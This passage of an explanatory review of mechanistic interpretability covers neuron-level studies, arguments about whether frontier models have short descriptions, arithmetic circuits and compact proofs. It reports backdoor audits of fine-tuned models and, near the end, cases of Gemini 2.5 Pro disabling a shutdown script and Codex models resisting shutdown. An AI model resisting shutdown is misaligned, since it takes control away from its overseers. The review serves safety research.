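Here x is the residual stream, and g and u are the neuron's fixed weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones, so the first sum acts as a gate. If the sums are 3 and −2, the gate is open and the activity is about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts about 5.7 times its output vector from the stream. If the sums are −3 and −2, the gate is nearly closed and the activity is only about 0.3. Because positive and negative activity have opposite effects, Cammarata counts them separately, as two poles of the neuron.

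In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but the definition of an interpretable neuron has also changed.

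The new estimates depend heavily on how weak an activation the auditor is willing to count. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one function if the auditor counts only strong activations and several related ones if the threshold is lower. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judged by their strong activations. The auditor also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing or two.

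Imperfect tools can also make neurons look messier than they are. One tool listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it examined only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata treats the percentages as rough and included them because early reviewers wanted a number.

### Tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, relies less on such judgements. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and an additional shared expert is always active.

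The group first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most of the neurons' effect came from activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and the group could also describe these most precisely.

A small rise in loss can still represent a substantial drop in ability. Under the same illustrative rule as for dictionaries, with a minimum loss of 1.5, a 2.9 per cent rise from a loss of 2.0 widens the gap above the minimum from 0.5 to 0.558, equivalent to losing about half the training compute. The group also describes restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, the weak activity that a neuron of this type produces when both sums are negative, as in the example above. The restored reasoning suggests that the cut had removed something that reasoning uses.

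Next, the group looked at how the model uses each neuron. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the result, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The group accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

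Clustering by use makes the number of jobs depend less on a reader's idea of what belongs together, but someone still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to be grouped together. Any clustering method will also find some groups in the uses of an arbitrary direction. The study therefore includes random directions as a baseline, similar to the comparison between trained and random networks that Méloux and colleagues recommend. Because the method alone could produce a low number of modes, the important measure is how much more cleanly the uses of neurons cluster than those of random directions.

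Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and described them in words. The group tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used a description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The judge simulated the neuron's activity token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73 per cent of the damage from ablating it, as a share of the most that could be undone.
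- The descriptions were good enough to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent figure is less impressive if neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of passages of either kind. The judge would wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one it flagged correctly. The third test is more demanding, because a description that only summarised known examples would give little help in exceeding them.

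### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons cover what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, using the J-lens to read its output vector. They did this work in Anthropic's Fellows programme.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". In 2024, the research organisation Transluce developed automatic descriptions of neurons so that people could search for them by meaning and steer them in groups. The description of this neuron's activations does not mention John.

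Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This measure differs from Cammarata's, and a neuron can score well on it while still responding to unrelated inputs, as the John neuron does. A researcher who knows what that neuron writes can follow its effect on the answer, but explaining why it fired still requires describing both situations in which it fires.

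They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model, so researchers can compare neurons in different layers without translating between them. When they studied how the model recalls facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make it get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. People can therefore interpret the parts of this mechanism, but a circuit that names only the most important neuron would leave out most of it.

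In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, with no labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features had also performed worse than trained classifiers. In steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods.

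Shone and Dunlap's most useful results came from comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, such as backdoors. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. This is a practical benefit of studying mechanisms, although the audits concerned models with planted behaviours.

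### Circuits made of neurons

Transluce had already used neurons to trace circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as autoencoder features. This removes one of the main reasons for using a dictionary of features, which was that circuits of neurons would have too many parts. They also built a system that finds the neurons that cause an output by using gradients to estimate how much each one contributes.

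It also removes the need to train transcoders, which has held back circuit studies of large open models. Cammarata reports similar audit results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, which is much closer to the frontier than Qwen3-14B. However, a circuit of MLP neurons like those Arora and colleagues found cannot by itself explain where attention heads attend, a gap it shares with the first attribution graphs.

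The number of neurons may be a bigger difficulty. The sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues all come from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model must keep active per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total.

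| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. At ten words each, describing every neuron the largest model needs for a single token would take almost 3 million words. A circuit for one behaviour should need far fewer neurons, since many of the neurons needed for a token will have little to do with that behaviour. But the ambitious programme aims to explain the whole model, and by this measure the task gets larger as models grow.

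Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent covers only the experts the router had chosen, and the shared expert stayed fully on. inneratom-ai calculated that the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons when the shared expert was counted. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. Goodfire's model may not have this problem, because its routing depends much less on which token it is handling.

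### Readable parts and readable computation

Several researchers who already had doubts about interpretability were unconvinced by the essay. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's article, Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

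Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because labelling the parts of a network is different from explaining what they do together. The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, found that accounts of individual neurons in its 432-parameter model did not add up to an explanation of the model's accuracy. Cammarata acknowledged to MIT Technology Review that what he announced is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

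Weak activations raise a similar problem because each may have little effect, but a model has so many that their effects can add up, as those of the seemingly unimportant pieces did in the decomposition by Bushnaq's group. Tigges and colleagues measured the combined effect of switching off the weak activations, which is better than testing them one at a time. However, average loss on text is a poor guide to how a model handles unusual inputs, where a safety problem might depend on something that rarely matters elsewhere.

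Explanations of a neuron also change with the dataset, according to a 2021 finding cited by Shone and Dunlap. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of a network should be judged by its predictions in new situations, because developers worry most about unexpected behaviour there. It proposes tests on gibberish, on tokens known to make models malfunction, on jailbreaks, and on random patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Descriptions of neurons could easily fail that check, because a neuron for Colorado is mostly active in text that is visibly about Colorado.

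A stronger test would begin with behaviours chosen at random from ordinary use of a large model such as Kimi K3. For each one, researchers would trace a circuit of neurons and attention heads, describe every part, and replace all the neurons in the circuit at once with activity simulated from the descriptions. They would hold everything outside the circuit at its average over all training text. Goodfire's simulation test concerned the damage from ablating a single neuron, but small errors could build up when hundreds of simulated neurons feed into one another. If the model still showed the behaviour, and the descriptions also predicted its mistakes on new prompts, researchers would have a faithful explanation of a computation in a large model in terms of its neurons. Repeating the test on larger models would show whether the circuits stay small enough for a person to follow.

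## Whether frontier model behaviour has a short mechanistic description

Every method described so far depends on large models being simple enough for a person to understand. Critics doubt that they are, and the answer depends on what has to be simple. A whole frontier model might have a short description. Or each of its behaviours might have one, so that a few pages could explain how the model names capital cities, even if explaining everything it does would fill a library. A safety guarantee, such as a promise that a model will never lie, requires a short description that is also accurate enough to rule out exceptions.

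### The compression argument

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that short explanations of large models probably don't exist. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A frontier model's abilities are in its weights, which take up terabytes.
2. People can work only with a short explanation, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. That means less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.
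3. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model to do the same thing.
4. A usable explanation must therefore leave a lot out, especially the unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer.
5. Risks often arise in those cases, so the explanation fails where safety most depends on it.

The kilobyte limit is the weakest step in the argument. Nobody can hold all of a web browser's source code in mind, but programmers can still understand it one part at a time, provided they can look up how the parts interact.

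For the third step, Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. That is true of rules about pixels, but a rule can be short if it refers to things the network has already computed. For example, InceptionV1 detects a car from windows above wheels. The window and wheel detectors need explanations too, but other behaviours can share those explanations. A model's full description could therefore be very long even though each behaviour adds only a little to it.

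Nor is size the whole problem, since ARC could not fully explain a model with 432 parameters.

The fourth step fits Google DeepMind's guess about a long tail of messy rules. If that guess is correct, a behaviour may have a short description that is usually accurate and a much longer one that is always accurate. The team is willing to ignore the messy rules or bound their effect, and accepts that its understanding will then be incomplete. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it can't rule out exceptions unless someone proves the bound.

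### How much a large model has to store

Factual knowledge is the clearest example of why a complete description has to be long. General principles can't tell us the year a university opened, so the description has to record it. If the year lies between 1500 and 2025, this takes about 9 bits, enough to distinguish 512 possibilities.

Researchers estimate how much a model can store by training it on data whose information content they know. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used random data, which a model can only memorise, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The result depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels.

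At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store

10¹² × 2 bits = 2 × 10¹² bits, or 250 gigabytes.

250 gigabytes is enough to store about 220 billion founding years. It is also 250 million times the kilobyte that Hendrycks and Hiscott allow. The other two estimates give about 100 and 450 gigabytes. A real model may use only part of its capacity, but even 1 per cent of 250 gigabytes is far more than anyone could read.

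Morris and colleagues' largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so these totals are extrapolations. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides indirect evidence about larger models. Li tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions, many of them about obscure facts. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models were not detectably more accurate than older ones of the same size, which suggests that developers have not found a way to pack facts into fewer parameters.

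A complete description of a frontier model therefore can't be short if it has to include the facts stored in the model. But an explanation of how the model retrieves those facts doesn't have to list them. A few pages can explain how a search program finds an entry in a database with a billion entries. Similarly, researchers could explain how a model retrieves founding years without listing the years.

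Reasoning and following instructions, unlike facts, evidently can fit into fewer parameters. Li accepts an estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard benchmarks. We therefore can't infer much from the storage estimates about how long an explanation of a skill has to be. But 7 billion parameters are still a very long description, and nobody has measured how much of that space holds messy rules.

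### Two explanations of addition

Arithmetic is a useful test case because the method children learn at school is short and exact. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on how language models do arithmetic into work that finds algorithms and work that finds collections of rules of thumb.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) belongs to the second camp. It covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four open models, the largest of which was Llama 3 70B. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, matter much for any one operation.

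Each of these neurons responds to a pattern. For example, one is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron promotes numbers ending in 8 and a third promotes numbers from 140 to 165. For 226 − 68, all three are active and 158 is the only number they all promote, so no single neuron has to compute the answer.

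The group matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, but the matching criterion was loose, since a neuron needed only a 60 per cent overlap with a rule to count. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. The rules did little to explain the model's mistakes. Problems that Llama got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, although these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

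Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a neater conclusion about three models, including two of the same ones. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix. If the number line winds around a cylinder once every ten numbers, then 7, 17 and 27 line up, and the height of each point shows its size. The models use several such windings at once:

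helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here a is the number, T is how many numbers make one full turn, and C is a matrix that converts these nine quantities into a direction in the residual stream. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer.

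To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched their nine-number approximation of the first number into a run with a different first number. This raised the right answer's score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 points when they patched in the model's real activity. A standard statistical summary with nine dimensions raised it by 6.1. They could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspected that the models use the same trigonometric identities as the small network that adds modulo 113, but said this might be only one of several methods working together.

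The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 8 follows a rule of thumb, but a neuron that reads the ten-number winding would be expected to respond the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths, one for rough size and one for final digits, also fit both accounts. The accounts disagree mainly over whether the neurons together carry out one general method or a collection of separate rules that happens to cover most cases.

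Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is a short description of how GPT-J represents numbers, but their description of what the neurons do with it is long and still incomplete. They described 4,587 important neurons with a trigonometric formula that has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 in all. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with the formula's predictions preserved roughly 75 per cent of the neurons' performance.

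Behaviours can also share a mechanism, which shortens the total description. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same base-10 addition for hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, for instance, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 into February. The study traced part of the addition to 28 neurons that write to windings like those in the helix. It focused on the addition step and covered only one model.

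### Proving that there are no exceptions

A finding that holds for most sums doesn't rule out a few strange failures. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations into guarantees. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The mechanism is simple. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

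There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The group could prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them, without understanding how it works. Knowing the mechanism allows shortcuts. For example, the group proved that if one of these models is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the original input. Other shortcuts use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number. A program then calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy.

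| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the detailed account of attention | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and the explanation leaves out three small effects that could each reduce the lead by up to 2 points. If the effects nearly cancel, the model gets the answer right. But unless the researcher can show why they cancel, the proof has to allow for a loss of 6 points and can't count the model as correct on that input.

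Small gaps of this kind multiply when one calculation feeds into another. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up across a network's layers.

The method is a strict way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, guarantees were tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. The method also shows that ruling out exceptions is much harder than describing a mechanism. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is easy to understand, but the 95.3 per cent guarantee leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong,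 and these models are far simpler than any useful language model.

Gross's group suggests replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded the work, now pursues a similar idea. Such estimates could be much tighter, but estimating that errors usually cancel does not rule out a rare input on which they don't.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a behaviour has a small circuit, researchers have to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how difficult this is for networks made of MLP layers. They asked whether a network contains a circuit, no larger than a given size, that by itself produces the same output as the whole network.

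For a single input, this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but no known method can find one quickly in every case. A network with only 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible sets of neurons. If the circuit has to work on every possible input, even checking it can be infeasible, and the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete problems. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that the problem remains hard if the network is shallow or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size.

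An easier problem is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. A researcher can switch neurons off one after another until the output changes, then restore the last one. The remaining circuit may still include many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think popular automated methods, which remove one part at a time, are solving this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits these methods find are often larger than necessary and often fail on new inputs.

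These results concern the hardest possible networks, and training may produce easier ones. The single-input problem can also be written as a logic problem, and existing solvers for such problems often succeed on practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Researchers are also looking for methods with guarantees, the subject of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). A circuit can be short and still be hard to find, so these results bear more on how hard the ambitious programme is to carry out than on whether short circuits exist.

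### Long reasoning and the use of tools

A circuit explains a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each becomes part of the input for the next. The model also samples each token partly at random. If it has a 10 per cent chance of writing "Wait" at some point and reconsidering its approach, two runs on the same prompt may reach different answers, and a circuit for the final token would not explain why.

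Google DeepMind's team says that standard techniques often break on such models. Many of these techniques use gradients, which measure how a very small change in one part affects another. A word can't change by a very small amount, so gradients can't trace an effect back through a word the model has chosen. Agents also read files, web pages and the output of other programs, so part of the reason for their behaviour is outside the model. The quickest way to find out what an agent will do may be to run it.

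A model's written reasoning can also make its behaviour easier to explain, because researchers can read it for a possible cause and test that cause by changing the prompt. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team added that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. This explanation is short and led to a correct prediction, but it doesn't involve a circuit. It also has exceptions in other models, as the research organisation Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

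A project supervised by the team found a short description that is closer to a mechanism. The researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from, and found that their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They then had the base model write the text while the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Much of what training added was apparently the ability to tell when to reconsider, though the experiment does not show how the model decides this.

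### More abstract, narrower or longer explanations

Hendrycks and Hiscott propose looking for short descriptions at a higher level, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of individual molecules. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part. Steering shows that working with these broad patterns can be useful. But a description of broad patterns loses unusual cases too, so their objection to circuits also applies to their alternative.

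Researchers could also explain a model only for a limited class of inputs. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether researchers could divide all the relevant data into small regions and explain the model in each, even if no single explanation covered them all. ARC did something similar for its 10-parameter model. A frontier model could have far too many regions to list, and a dangerous input might fall outside the regions that researchers had studied. Developers could try to detect such inputs and pass them to a person, but the detector would have to work reliably on inputs that nobody had anticipated.

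An explanation's length matters much less if people don't have to read it. Gross and colleagues' guarantees already work this way, since a program does the calculation and people only need to trust its logic. A computer could process a 250-gigabyte explanation, so the kilobyte limit would be irrelevant. The explanation would still have to show why small errors cancel, and if there is no compact reason, the calculation could take as much computation as testing every input. Someone also has to define exactly what the program should prove, which is easy for "outputs the largest number" but much harder for "never deceives its developers".
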